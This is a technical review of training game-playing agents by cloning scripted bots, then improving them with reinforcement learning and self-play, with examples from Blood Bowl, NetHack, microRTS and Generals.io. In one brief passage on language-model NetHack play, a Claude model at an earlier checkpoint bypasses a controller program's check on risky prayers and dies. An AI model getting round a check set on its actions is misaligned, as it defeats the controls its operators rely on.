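The strongest teacher produced the weakest students, and the weakest teacher produced the strongest. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how often the teachers inspected the relevant files before acting. DeepSeek did so before 13.4% of its actions and Claude before 2.5%. When they excluded DeepSeek's relevant inspections from the training signal, the larger student's score fell to 17.2%, compared with 19.1% when they excluded the same number of turns at random. The difference is small but supports their explanation. A teacher that can guess what a file contains doesn't show a less knowledgeable student how to find out, much as a script's hidden memory doesn't appear on the screen.

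A similar effect appears in games. Zhang, Rong and colleagues also trained their language model to imitate a hand-written search program, whose strength they set by allowing between 5 and 1,000 simulations per move. Imitation improved the model's play, but the benefit shrank as the teacher became much stronger, and the 5-simulation teacher gave the best results. They attribute this to the gap in skill and the difference in strategy between teacher and model.

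Having the teacher label the states the student reaches, as DAgger does, doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *SOD* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied small models that use software tools while a larger teacher model evaluates each step. The teacher's guidance became less reliable after a student made a faulty tool call, because the teacher would rarely have produced the resulting situation itself. The paper's method, which gives that guidance less weight and also includes reinforcement learning, raised the smallest student's average score from 20.0% with ordinary guidance to 24.2%, compared with 61.6% for the teacher.

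Changing the examples can make a strong teacher easier to learn from. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that models with up to 3 billion parameters did not consistently benefit from larger teachers or long chains of reasoning, and learned better from a mixture of simple and complex examples. *Coaching Qwen3 Coder 30B to Think Like a CodeClash Arena Agent* (Zhang, 2026) describes training a model to write and revise programs that play the game BattleSnake. Plain imitation of other models often led to programs that would not run. Training on examples rewritten to explain what the teacher had observed and why it acted helped the student beat its original version by 9 rounds to 3, but the student still lost all 15 rounds to the teacher, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

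### The options for a deterministic script

If a script is deterministic and the student sees everything the script uses, neither averaging nor filtering by results can correct the script's mistakes. An imperfect clone might still improve on a bad rule by accident, for example if the network is too simple to learn an odd exception, but the training doesn't favour helpful accidents over harmful ones.

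A clone trained on several scripts with different faults can average out their mistakes. Suppose three scripts each choose the right move 70% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and there is only one wrong move. The majority is then right 78% of the time. Voting doesn't help in situations where all three scripts make the same mistake. A programmer could also run the vote directly, without training a clone. Averaging should also help with game bots that make random mistakes on purpose to give weaker players a chance.

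Otherwise, the student needs information from the game itself, either through search or by trying other actions and seeing the results. A script can finish as many games as AggreVaTe needs, but the results are noisy. If two moves' chances of winning differ by five percentage points, the script would have to finish about 800 games after each move for that difference to equal two standard errors. A network can reduce this number by learning from similar positions together, but it still needs many games. A programmer who can run that many games can also let the student finish them instead of the script, which turns the method into reinforcement learning.

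## How can reinforcement learning take a clone past its teacher?

Reinforcement learning trains the clone to maximise reward instead of matching the teacher's moves, so it no longer rewards copying the script's mistakes. In theory, the teacher's skill then no longer limits the clone, but the first updates often destroy what the clone has already learned. Successful methods differ mainly in how they prevent this.

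### The performance difference lemma

Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the expected return from state $s$ if the policy $\pi$ makes every remaining decision, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ the expected return if the player first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. The *advantage* of an action is the difference between them:

$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$$

For the hold-at-20 script in the Pig position at 78 points against 99, rolling has an advantage of at least $5/6-1/7\approx0.69$.

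The *performance difference lemma* relates these advantages to the gap between any two policies $\pi'$ and $\pi$:

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\big[A^\pi(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

The states and actions on the right come from games that $\pi'$ plays, but $\pi$ determines the advantages. The proof uses the fact that $Q^\pi(s_h,a_h)$ is the average of $r_h+V^\pi(s_{h+1})$, which makes each term of the sum the average of $r_h+V^\pi(s_{h+1})-V^\pi(s_h)$. When we add up the terms, the values of all the later states cancel, leaving the total reward of $\pi'$ minus the value of the opening position under $\pi$. The average of that value is $J(\pi)$. Ross and Bagnell's formula for AggreVaTe is the special case in which $\pi$ is the teacher.

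Let $\pi'$ take the action with the highest advantage in every state. The advantages in a state average to zero under $\pi$'s own choices, so the highest one is never negative, and $\pi'$ plays at least as well as $\pi$. If some other policy does better than $\pi$ from some state, then the sum in the lemma is positive for games that start there, so at least one state must offer an action with a positive advantage. From that state, $\pi'$ does better than $\pi$, so $\pi'$ is an improvement unless $\pi$ is already optimal from every state.

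One round of this may not improve results from the start of the game, because the better action may be in a state that the player never reaches. But the next round calculates advantages for the improved policy, and a move that leads to that state may now have a positive advantage. With exact advantages, at most $H$ rounds produce an optimal policy, because each round makes decisions optimal at one more time step, starting from the last. AggreVaTe never recalculates advantages for the improved policy, because it always has the teacher finish the game.

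Real learners have to estimate advantages from the games they play, and they learn little about states they don't visit. TreasureDash, a small test from *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, shows how this can keep them from finding the best plan. The player has 40 steps in a corridor. Always walking right collects 20 pieces of gold worth one point each. Walking left leads to a staircase that gives 20 points and ends the game. The best plan is to collect eight pieces and then walk to the stairs, for 28 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents settled at between 20 and 23 points, and further training did not help. If a player otherwise always walks right, a single step left only wastes time, so the learner gets no evidence that many such steps in a row would earn more points.

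### From advantages to updates

Most of the algorithms in this section minimise some version of the following loss, where $\hat A_n$ is an estimate of the advantage:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\hat A_n\log\pi_\theta(a_n\mid s_n)$$

This is the cloning loss, except that the actions are the learner's own and each one has a weight. A positive weight makes the action more probable, and a negative weight makes it less probable.

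The learner can only reinforce an action it sometimes tries. A perfect copy of the Pig script never rolls at 78 against 99, so it would never learn that rolling is better. Many algorithms therefore add a small bonus for keeping some randomness in the policy.

*Actor-critic* methods estimate advantages by training a second output of the network, the *critic*, to predict $V^\pi(s)$, then comparing what happened after an action with that prediction. Pezzotti used A2C, an actor-critic method, for MimicBot.

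### Why start from a clone?

If every game has the same result, every advantage is zero and the learner gets no training signal. This happens with random Blood Bowl players, which scored no touchdowns in 350,000 games, so with 95% confidence they score less than once in about 117,000 games. A learner that starts from the clone sees both good and bad results in its first few games, and can begin to tell which actions led to them.

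Pezzotti's reinforcement learning stage with cloning updates lasted 12 million steps, or roughly 12,000 games at about 1,000 decisions per side. The random players played far more games than that without achieving anything.

### Policy collapse

Pezzotti first tried A2C on the clone without any safeguard. The bot played well at the start, but soon could neither win nor score. He calls this *policy collapse* and attributes it to the critic. Cloning trains the network only to choose actions, so the critic's predictions of results are arbitrary at first.

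Suppose one move leads to a position with a true value of 0.6 and another to a position worth 0.4. If the untrained critic values them at 0.1 and 0.3, A2C will make the worse move more probable. This happens because A2C normally uses the rewards from only a few steps and relies on the critic's estimate for the rest of the game. If it used the results of complete games instead, errors in the critic would only add noise. MimicBot's critic also shares most of its network with the policy, so training the critic can disturb the features the policy depends on.

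Once the bot stops scoring, it is in much the same situation as a random player. In Pezzotti's analysis of the collapsed network, the critic valued every position at zero. That was probably accurate by then, and it left the algorithm with no advantages to learn from.

Collapse can have causes other than an untrained critic. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) started with a NetHack clone that averaged 5,218 points as a human Monk. They trained only the critic for 500 million steps before changing the policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning still reduced the average score to 647, below the 776 of a network trained from scratch.

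They attribute this to the order in which the learner meets situations. The clone rarely leaves the first dungeon level, so nearly all its early training games take place there. Each update changes weights that the network also uses on deeper levels. The learner seldom visits those levels, so nothing corrects the damage.

Wołczyk and colleagues use a toy example to show how reinforcement learning can erase a skill the policy already has. A walker must go right along a line to fetch an apple, then left to bring it home. Its policy has two parameters, a bias that affects both trips equally and a weight on a signal that differs between them. They first trained the walker on the return trip. If it learned to go left mainly through the bias, it also went left when it should have been fetching the apple. Reinforcement learning corrected this by changing the bias, which also made the walker forget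 how to return. The further away the apple was, the longer the walker went without practising the return, and the more it forgot.

A robot experiment supports the same explanation. The robot had to complete four tasks in a row, and its network had already mastered two of them. When those two came last, the robot lost its skill at them while learning the first two, and ended up no better than a robot trained from scratch. With the same network and tasks, it forgot nothing if the familiar two came first.

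### MimicBot's alternating updates

Pezzotti's remedy is to keep cloning during reinforcement learning. The training alternates between two kinds of update:

1. Make 40 A2C updates from games against the script.
2. Make 40 cloning updates from the script's recorded games.

Each update uses five decisions, so each half of the cycle uses 200 decisions. The cloning updates keep the policy close to the script while the critic learns to predict results. After 12 million steps, Pezzotti turned off the cloning updates and continued with A2C alone. In his training curves, the bot kept its initial skill during the mixed stage and slowly improved. Its performance did not collapse when the cloning stopped.

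This fits his explanation, because the critic had been learning for 12 million steps by then. Forgetting is also probably a smaller problem in Blood Bowl than in NetHack. Every Blood Bowl game runs through the same 16 turns, so even a weak learner keeps practising the later ones. But Pezzotti did not first train the critic with the policy frozen, which would have tested the explanation directly.

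The method also has a weakness: the mixed stage reused the same 300,000 recorded decisions, when the script could easily have supplied fresh games throughout. If the algorithm used each game step once, this stage went through the recorded decisions about 40 times, whereas the original clone had stopped improving on new data after 12 passes.

Pezzotti suggests also using cloning updates when the rewards change. Designers often give a learner extra rewards for intermediate goals and later remove them. Removing them changes the values that the critic has learned, which could cause another collapse. Cloning updates could protect the policy while the critic adjusts.

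### Did MimicBot overtake the script?

The paper's results table has a row and a column for each bot, so every pairing appears twice. The two entries agree for most pairings, but they differ for this version of MimicBot against the script. The average touchdowns differ too, so the entries probably come from separate matches.

| Match (300 games) | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
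| Clone against script | 61 | 99 | 140 | 0.368 | 0.324–0.412 |
| MimicBot against script, one entry | 114 | 97 | 89 | 0.542 | 0.495–0.588 |
| MimicBot against script, other entry | 101 | 101 | 98 | 0.505 | 0.459–0.551 |
| MimicBot against clone | 174 | 75 | 51 | 0.705 | 0.662–0.748 |

MimicBot clearly improved on the clone. It beat the clone easily, and it scored more than four standard errors higher against the script than the clone did, whichever entry we use.

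Both intervals include 0.5, so the table does not establish Pezzotti's claim that MimicBot "consistently" beats the script at this stage. If we treat the entries as two matches and combine them, the score is 0.523, with an interval from 0.49 to 0.56. The script's uneven results against itself add uncertainty.

Results against other opponents also suggest that MimicBot and the script were about equal. Against the two strongest bots in the paper, MimicBot scored 0.25 and 0.30, and the script scored 0.27 and 0.25. MimicBot did better than the script against the clone, 0.71 to 0.63. But it averaged 3.15 touchdowns against a random player, fewer than either the script or the clone.

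MimicBot reached this level by departing from the script rather than copying it more accurately. It learned to hold back pieces that were not in contact with the enemy and to arrange them so that opponents could not slip through to score, which the script does not do. It also handed the ball between pieces more often than the clone did.

### Two penalties for leaving the clone's policy

Many other methods add the pull towards the clone to the reinforcement learning loss as a penalty. Let $\pi_0$ be the reference policy, usually the clone before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the learner's probabilities have moved from it in a given state:

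$$D(s)=\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid s)\ln\frac{\pi_0(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}$$

It is zero if the probabilities are identical. If the reference policy always takes the same action in a state, it equals the ordinary cloning loss there. Wołczyk and colleagues compare two penalties that average $D(s)$ over different states:

$$L_{\text{recorded}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B}}\big[D(s)\big]\qquad\qquad L_{\text{kickstart}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_\theta}\big[D(s)\big]$$

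The first uses a fixed set $\mathcal{B}$ of recorded states. MimicBot's cloning updates do nearly the same thing, with the script's own moves as targets. The second, *kickstarting*, uses the states the learner reaches in its current games.

Kickstarting works when the reference policy plays reasonably well in the states where the learner begins, as a clone trained on whole games usually does. If the reference policy has never learned the opening of the task, the learner copies meaningless behaviour there. Kickstarting failed completely in the robot experiment and in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the reference policy had been trained only on the later rooms.

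The penalty on recorded states worked in both of those cases. It lets the learner change its behaviour at the start while preserving the later skills that it does not yet get far enough to use. The robot trained with this penalty completed all four tasks in 80% of attempts. Even 100 recorded states preserved most of the robot's skill, although performance on the familiar tasks dropped further at first.

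A scripted teacher could itself label the states that the learner reaches, as in DAgger. This would avoid preserving the clone's copying errors, but it would bring back the problem of the script's hidden memory.

### NetHack: large gains, but still below the bot

Piterbarg and colleagues trained models on a weighted sum of the cloning and reinforcement learning losses in every update, with the same 48-hour limit and mix of starting roles as in their cloning experiments. The best model, an LSTM trained with strategy labels, averaged 1,551 points, up from 931 with cloning alone. AutoAscend, the scripted teacher, averaged 8,556.

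Reinforcement learning helped the small networks most. It raised the score of the LSTM without labels from 658 to 1,204, but the transformer without labels only went from 1,318 to 1,326. The transformers were slower and less stable to train, so the fixed 48-hour training limit put them at a disadvantage. After reinforcement learning, the best LSTM survived for 11,435 turns, compared with 6,983 for its cloned version, but it still rarely left the first dungeon level.

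Wołczyk and colleagues started from a much stronger clone, which Tuyls and colleagues had trained, and played only as a human Monk. They tested each method over 1,000 games per training run:

| Training | Mean score | Mean dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from scratch | 776 | 1.06 |
| Clone, no reinforcement learning | 5,218 | – |
| Clone, then plain reinforcement learning | 647 | 1.02 |
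| With a penalty on changes to important weights | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| With a penalty on recorded states | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| With kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 |

Kickstarting raised the clone's score from 30% to 61% of the 17,274 points that its teacher, AutoAscend, averages in the same role. This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can improve a clone of a script, but the clone still scored well below its teacher. Its scores in individual games ranged from about 1,000 to 50,000 points.

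The strength of the initial clone seems to matter. Wołczyk and colleagues cite earlier Monk experiments by Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues, in which networks that started from random weights and trained with similar penalties averaged 2,090 points with kickstarting and 2,809 with recorded data. The networks and the amount of training also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting point.

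Kickstarting is also less effective at preserving skills that the learner rarely uses in its own games. To measure skill deeper in the dungeon, Wołczyk and colleagues had AutoAscend play until it reached a particular level, saved the game and let the learner continue from there. On the fourth level, both penalties preserved or improved the learner's play. In Sokoban, a side branch where the player pushes boulders into pits, the penalty on recorded states preserved the skill better. The learner almost never reached Sokoban in its own games, so kickstarting had almost no Sokoban states to train on. Sokoban brings little immediate reward, but it contains equipment that helps later. Combining the two penalties might keep the advantages of both, but the researchers left that for future work.

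### Newer NetHack agents

Recent research on NetHack has mostly trained agents from scratch, with far more play. *Scalable Option Learning* describes a *hierarchical* agent in which a controller switches between two learned behaviours, one that earns points and one that recovers health. The controller also sets how long each behaviour runs, up to 128 steps. The agent trained for 30 billion steps, which took about two weeks on one graphics card. Playing as a Monk, it clearly outscored ordinary reinforcement learning agents and was still improving when training ended. The same was true for two weaker roles.

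*Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) lets the controller mix several rewards instead of choosing one. The rewards were for exploring, returning to earlier levels, eating, finding better armour and gaining experience. After 40 billion steps, the agent explored more of the dungeon than the agents it was compared with. An ordinary agent tended to keep descending, and so entered an early side branch in fewer than half of its games. Matthews and colleagues conclude that the benefit came from better exploration. The controller did not seem to help by planning further ahead, since changing how heavily it weighed distant rewards made little difference. A clone can also provide some of the benefit of better exploration, because its teacher has already found useful places to go.

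We cannot tell from these results whether reinforcement learning has overtaken AutoAscend. The agent in *Scalable Option Learning* used a reduced set of actions and a modified command for eating. Matthews and colleagues allowed every action but trained their agent to reveal new parts of the map, not to score points. Both papers compare their agents with other learners. A fair test against AutoAscend would need the same role, rules and measure of success for both players.

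The choice of measure affects what the learner becomes good at. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* points out that weak monsters keep appearing on the early levels, so an agent can collect points indefinitely without progressing. It recommends rewarding exploration, which is limited because the dungeon is finite. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), which trains language agents on the game's score, also reports a separate measure of progress for this reason. In the experiments of Wołczyk and colleagues, however, kickstarting gave the best results on every measure of progress, including depth and exploration, so its higher score did not come just from staying near the entrance.

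Language models have also produced high individual scores. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) describes a game in which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 25,822 points using a controller program that blocked risky prayers. At an earlier checkpoint, it had bypassed the program's check, prayed at the wrong time and died with 576 points. But one game is weak evidence of average strength, and the kickstarted Monk also had games far above its average. This is also not an example of reinforcement learning from a clone.

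### What the penalty costs

A penalty that prevents collapse also discourages improvement. Suppose the reference policy always takes one action in some state, and another action would raise the expected return by $\Delta$. With kickstarting at strength $\lambda$, a learner that takes the better action with probability $p$ gains $p\Delta$ but pays a penalty of $-\lambda\ln(1-p)$. It does best when

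$$1-p=\frac{\lambda}{\Delta}$$

if $\Delta$ is larger than $\lambda$. Otherwise it does best to keep copying the reference policy. In the Pig position, $\Delta$ is about 0.7. With $\lambda=0.1$, the learner would correct most of the script's blunder but still hold about 14% of the time. With $\lambda=1$, it would always hold. It would also keep every mistake that costs less than $\lambda$, so a constant penalty can leave a large number of small errors in place.

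Wołczyk and colleagues also warn that a penalty can stop a learner from improving if the reference policy is poor. In their NetHack experiments, they reduced the strength of kickstarting by 0.002% at every training step, which halves it about every 35,000 steps, but kept the penalty on recorded states at full strength. Kickstarting may therefore have performed better partly because its penalty faded, not only because it used the learner's own states. Running both penalties with the same schedule would separate the two effects.

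Pezzotti removed the penalty for departing from the script all at once. This is simpler than fading it out, but the programmer has to choose when to do it. If the penalty ends before the critic is reliable, the policy may collapse, and if it lasts too long, the learner spends most of its training near the script. Fading the penalty gradually makes the timing matter less. Neither schedule protects rare skills once the penalty is gone, so a programmer might continue to hold the learner to the script only on a small set of recorded states from situations like Sokoban.

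## What does self-play add?

After reinforcement learning against the script, MimicBot played about as well as its teacher. It could have kept training against the same script, but a learner gets less information from an opponent it usually beats, because the results vary less. If the learner wins with probability $p$ and there are no draws, the variance of the result is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 in an even match but only 0.0475 at a win rate of 95%.

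A fixed opponent also leaves some mistakes unpunished. The Blood Bowl script never throws a pass, so a learner that plays only against the script loses nothing by leaving a distant receiver unmarked.

In self-play, the learner plays against a copy of itself, which improves as it does. Matches stay close, so the reward continues to show which actions helped. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes this as a natural curriculum because each opponent is about as strong as the learner.

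### Cycles and forgotten opponents

Self-play can also lead a learner back to a strategy it has already left behind. If a learner plays rock, paper, scissors and each new version is the best reply to the one before, a version that always plays rock is followed by one that always plays paper, then one that always plays scissors. Each version wins every game against its predecessor, but after three rounds of training the learner always plays rock again.

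*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a paper on OpenAI's bot for the team game Dota 2, calls a related failure *strategy collapse*. An agent needs only a few strategies to beat the latest version of itself, so it forgets how to play against other styles. The paper links cyclic strategies to games with simultaneous moves or hidden information. Blood Bowl has neither, so in principle it has a best policy that requires no bluffing. But imperfect players can still form a cycle if each has a weakness that the next one exploits.

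The usual remedy is to keep a pool of past versions as opponents. *Fictitious self-play* trains the learner against all of them equally often. With one rock player and one paper player in the pool, the best reply is paper, which scores 0.75 on average. The learner switches to scissors only once paper players outnumber rock players by more than two to one. Over time the pool approaches equal shares of the three moves, and no reply to that mixture scores more than 0.5. The newest version can still be easy to beat on its own.

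Playing all past versions equally often wastes many games on weak opponents. *Prioritised* fictitious self-play therefore chooses an opponent $B$ according to the learner's win rate against it, $x_B$:

$$P(B)=\frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_C f(x_C)}$$

Suppose the learner beats three past versions of itself in 95%, 50% and 20% of games. With $f(x)=x(1-x)$, it plays them 10%, 55% and 35% of the time, so it mostly meets opponents near its own level. With $f(x)=(1-x)^2$, the shares are 0.3%, 28% and 72%, so it concentrates on the opponent it usually loses to.

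OpenAI's Dota 2 bot played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past ones, and met a past version less often after beating it. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) uses a simpler rule that picks the latest version with a fixed probability and otherwise picks any earlier one at random. Raising that probability gives the agent more games against the latest version but less variety in its opponents.

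A pool of past versions contains only styles the learner has used. A scripted bot adds a different style, and because the script never changes, any drop in the learner's skill against that style will be noticed.

### MimicBot's self-play stage

Pezzotti trained MimicBot against ten opponents, eight using copies of its own policy and two using the script. The program updated the eight copies every 500 game states, about half the number of decisions one side makes in a game. This self-play stage lasted 1.5 million states, an eighth as long as the earlier stage that mixed reinforcement learning with cloning. MimicBot did not play against a pool of older versions of itself, so only the games against the script helped prevent forgetting.

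The self-play version won 126, drew 97 and lost 77 of its 300 games against the script. The results table also has a second entry for this pairing, with 116 wins, 102 draws and 82 losses. Against its predecessor, the version trained without self-play, it won 137, drew 90 and lost 73. The table below gives scores, with draws as half a win. It combines the two entries where they differ, and also combines the results against the two strongest bots in the paper, which are this same self-play bot with hand-written rules added:

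| Opponent | Script | MimicBot before self-play | MimicBot after self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | – | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Clone | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| MimicBot before self-play | 0.48 | – | 0.61 |
| Two strongest bots | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.34 |

The self-play version scored 0.57 against the script, about four standard errors above 0.5. That score alone is not enough to show that it is stronger, because one side also scored 0.57 when the script played itself. But the self-play version also did much better than the script did against the clone and the two strongest bots, so it is the first version of MimicBot that was clearly stronger than its teacher.

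Self-play did not help the bot against the random player. The bot averaged 3.18 touchdowns per game, compared with 3.15 before self-play and 3.95 for the script, and was the only one in the paper that did not win all 300 games. Its training did not include random opponents, and a policy that suits close games may be too cautious against a weak opponent.

Self-play may not have caused the improvement. MimicBot's score against the script rose by only about two standard errors, and Pezzotti does not report a version that trained for another 1.5 million states against the script alone. Any additional training might have produced the same gain. A control run with ten scripted opponents instead of two would have tested this.

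The self-play version also began to pass the ball. A pass covers more distance than a handoff to a nearby team-mate, and is riskier. The script never passes, so the clone had no examples to copy. Pezzotti found passes in 20 games that the self-play version played against the script, and in the games of the bots built from it. These passes show that the policy learned something the script doesn't do, but they don't show whether passing helped it win, or whether it would also have learned to pass by playing the script for longer.

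### Beating one opponent and playing well

An agent that trains against a single opponent can become extremely good at beating it and still be weak. Orsula (2024) demonstrated this in *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, training simulated robot arms for a competition whose organisers supplied a baseline agent. One agent trained only against that baseline. Another trained by self-play against a pool of up to 25 frozen opponents, with a new version of itself added every 1,000 episodes. Both learned from scratch, with the same algorithm and settings.

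| Match | Average score |
|---|---|
| Trained only on the baseline, against the baseline | 14.5–0.1 |
| Trained by self-play, against the baseline | 6.1–0.2 |
| Trained only on the baseline, against trained by self-play | 0.7–14.3 |

The agent without self-play did more than twice as well as the self-play agent in goals against the baseline, but lost their direct match by almost 14 goals. Orsula concludes that it had overfitted to the baseline. There was only one agent of each kind, so the exact margins could change with another training run, but luck is unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

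The self-play agent kept getting better, but its average reward hardly rose for most of its training, largely because its opponents were improving too.

In an earlier example from a fighting game, Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee*, trained agents against the game's built-in bot until they could beat it at its highest difficulty. Some won with a trick in which they stood at the edge of the stage and took the first hit of a two-part attack. When the second part missed, the bot fell to its death. None of these agents would have challenged even a weak competitive human player.

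After two weeks of self-play, another network knocked out each of ten ranked professionals more often than they knocked it out. But self-play against a pool of past versions can still miss a strategy that an outsider can easily find. One player found that crouching at the edge of the stage made the network stop attacking and eventually fall off the other side. Firoiu and colleagues suggest that the network's past versions had never crouched there, so it had never had to respond.

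A self-play agent can do well against one kind of opponent and worse against another. In a card-based action game described in *Deep RL Agent for a Real-Time Action Strategy Game* (2020), the best self-play agent scored 64.5% against the rule-based bot but only 37.3% against a bot that used tree search. Testing only against the rule-based bot would not have revealed that the game already had a stronger bot.

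### Mixing self-play with scripted opponents

Several microRTS projects have used scripts as training opponents, not as teachers. In *Gym-μRTS*, Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) first trained agents only against CoacAI, the script that won the 2020 competition. These agents often lost to WorkerRush, a much simpler script. Huang and colleagues then gave 6 of the 24 parallel training games to three other scripts, including WorkerRush. This improved the agents' overall results, considerably with one way of issuing commands and slightly with another.

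Goodfriend took the opposite route with the agent that won the 2023 competition. The agent began with self-play against current and past versions of itself, without a clone or any scripted opponents. After this stage, it won 91% of games against a set of competition bots, but only 20% against CoacAI. Goodfriend then continued training with half of the games against CoacAI, and later split that half between CoacAI and Mayari, the 2021 winner. The final agent won 98% of games overall and about 90% against each of those two scripts.

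Self-play had therefore left a weakness that CoacAI could exploit, and playing CoacAI directly corrected it. The size of the effect is uncertain because Goodfriend also changed the rewards and parts of the network during this stage. The high win rates against CoacAI and Mayari also came against training opponents, and the air hockey experiment showed that such results are a poor guide to general strength.

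The developers of the training software had found no benefit from self-play in microRTS. Goodfriend later discovered a bug that probably contributed to this result. When the agent was the second player, the software showed it neutral resources as if they belonged to its opponent.

Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, tested one of their agents against both training opponents and new ones. The agent had learned by ordinary reinforcement learning against a mixture of scripted bots and past versions of itself. On one of its training maps, it played six of the outside bots it had trained with, winning at least 98% of decisive games against five of them and 61% against the sixth. It also won at least 96% against four bots it had not trained with, but only 55% against obiBotKenobi,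 another unfamiliar bot, and 1% against Goodfriend's agent.

Training against a mixed pool can therefore produce an agent that plays well against many new opponents but is almost helpless against a particular strong one. A second agent, trained for just as long against the same pool but built to follow strategic commands, raised those two win rates to 97% and 34%. Changing an agent's design, and not just its opponents, can thus make it more robust. Leenders and colleagues trained only one agent of each kind, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

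### Can self-play do without the clone?

In self-play, the clone serves only as a starting point, and two agents for the game Generals.io show what can replace it in that role. In this game, two players expand their territory on a grid, with most of the map hidden, and try to capture each other's base, the *general*. The strongest scripted bot, Human.exe, checks about thirty plans in a fixed order each turn and carries out the first that applies.

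Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, began with a clone of human players. From 347,000 recorded games, they selected 16,320 that were recent, not too long and included at least one highly rated player. They then improved the clone by self-play. They also added rewards for having more land, larger armies and more castles than the opponent. These rewards depend only on changes in a measure of the position, a form that leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. In the final version, the learner faced its three most recent predecessors. Each pair of versions played 2,000 games:

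| Version | Win rate against the clone | Against self-play only | Against self-play with added rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 68.8% | – | 28.1% |
| Self-play with added rewards | 73.6% | 71.9% | – |
| The same, with a pool of three predecessors | 73.6% | 78.4% | 70.2% |

Self-play improved greatly on the clone, but without the added rewards the agent became too aggressive and good defenders could exploit it. The last two versions did equally well against the clone, yet one won 70% of its games against the other. Testing only against the clone would not have shown that the pool of predecessors made a difference.

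The clone was rated 144 points below Human.exe, which corresponds to an expected score of about 0.30. The final agent won 54.8% of 529 games against Human.exe (95% interval 50.6% to 59.0%). Human.exe was not the teacher here, but as with MimicBot, the clone was weaker than the script and the trained agent was slightly stronger.

A year later, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, removed the clone, the added rewards and the pool of predecessors:

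| | 2025 agent | 2026 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Clone of human players | Random network |
| Reward | Win or loss, plus added rewards | Win or loss |
| Self-play opponents | Three most recent predecessors | Current version only |
| Reinforcement learning | 36 hours on one GPU | Seven days on four GPUs |
| Result against Human.exe | 54.8% of 529 games | 13 wins in 13 games |

The new agent came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public server. It beat the two strongest human players 189 to 67 and 32 to 18. It also won 22 of 23 games against the 2025 agent, and lost the other because its connection failed.

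A random player in a full-size game rarely captures the enemy general, so at first almost no games would have a winner. Straka and colleagues solved this by starting the two generals only two to six steps apart. Whenever the agent won at least 60% of 512 test games against a random opponent, the program increased the distance, until after five stages the generals started 17 to 28 steps apart, as in real games. The short distances produced both wins and losses from the beginning, as a clone does elsewhere.

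The agent also avoided serious trouble with cycles, even though it trained only against its current version. One possible reason is that the network used in competition was a running average of the parameters over roughly the last 1,000 training iterations. Straka and colleagues suggest that the averaged network keeps skills against opponents that the latest version no longer meets. After early training, the averaged network was rated 65 points higher on average than the latest version, equivalent to a score of 0.59 in a direct match.

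These results show that a clone is unnecessary in Generals.io, but one might still help. The 2026 agent had almost 19 times as many GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, a different type of network and a simulator thousands of times faster. Straka and colleagues did not test a version that started from a clone. They did test the added rewards, which put agents 150 rating points ahead after 24 hours but only 90 after 48. A clone's head start might shrink in the same way.

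Clones are more valuable when games are slow to simulate or when an agent learns too little from an easy version of the game. This may be true of Blood Bowl, where an earlier bot that started with simplified games still failed to beat a random player consistently. In microRTS, Goodfriend's competition agent took 70 GPU-days to train and relied on hand-designed rewards. In later work, Goodfriend started from a clone of Mayari and used the same recorded games to train the critic to predict the winner. Reinforcement learning could then begin with a useful critic and a reward based only on winning or losing. Training the critic first also addresses the problem Pezzotti blamed for MimicBot's policy collapse, which was an untrained critic.

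### Self-play that still imitates

Some training methods for language models use the name "self-play" but keep the demonstrations as their target. The best known is SPIN, introduced in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024). It starts with prompts $x$ and human answers $y$. In each round, the previous version of the model, $\pi_k$, writes its own answer $y'$ to each prompt. The new version $\pi$ then learns to prefer the human answer by maximising

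$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_k(y\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_k(y'\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\beta$ is a positive constant and $\sigma(t)=-\ln(1+e^{-t})$, which increases with $t$. The objective increases when the model makes human answers more probable, and its own earlier answers less probable, than before.

A short calculation shows how close this is to cloning. At the start of a round, $\pi$ equals $\pi_k$, so both logarithms are zero and the slope of $\sigma$ is 1/2. The model's own answers contribute nothing to the average gradient at this point, because a policy's probabilities always sum to 1. What remains is

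$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\ln\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

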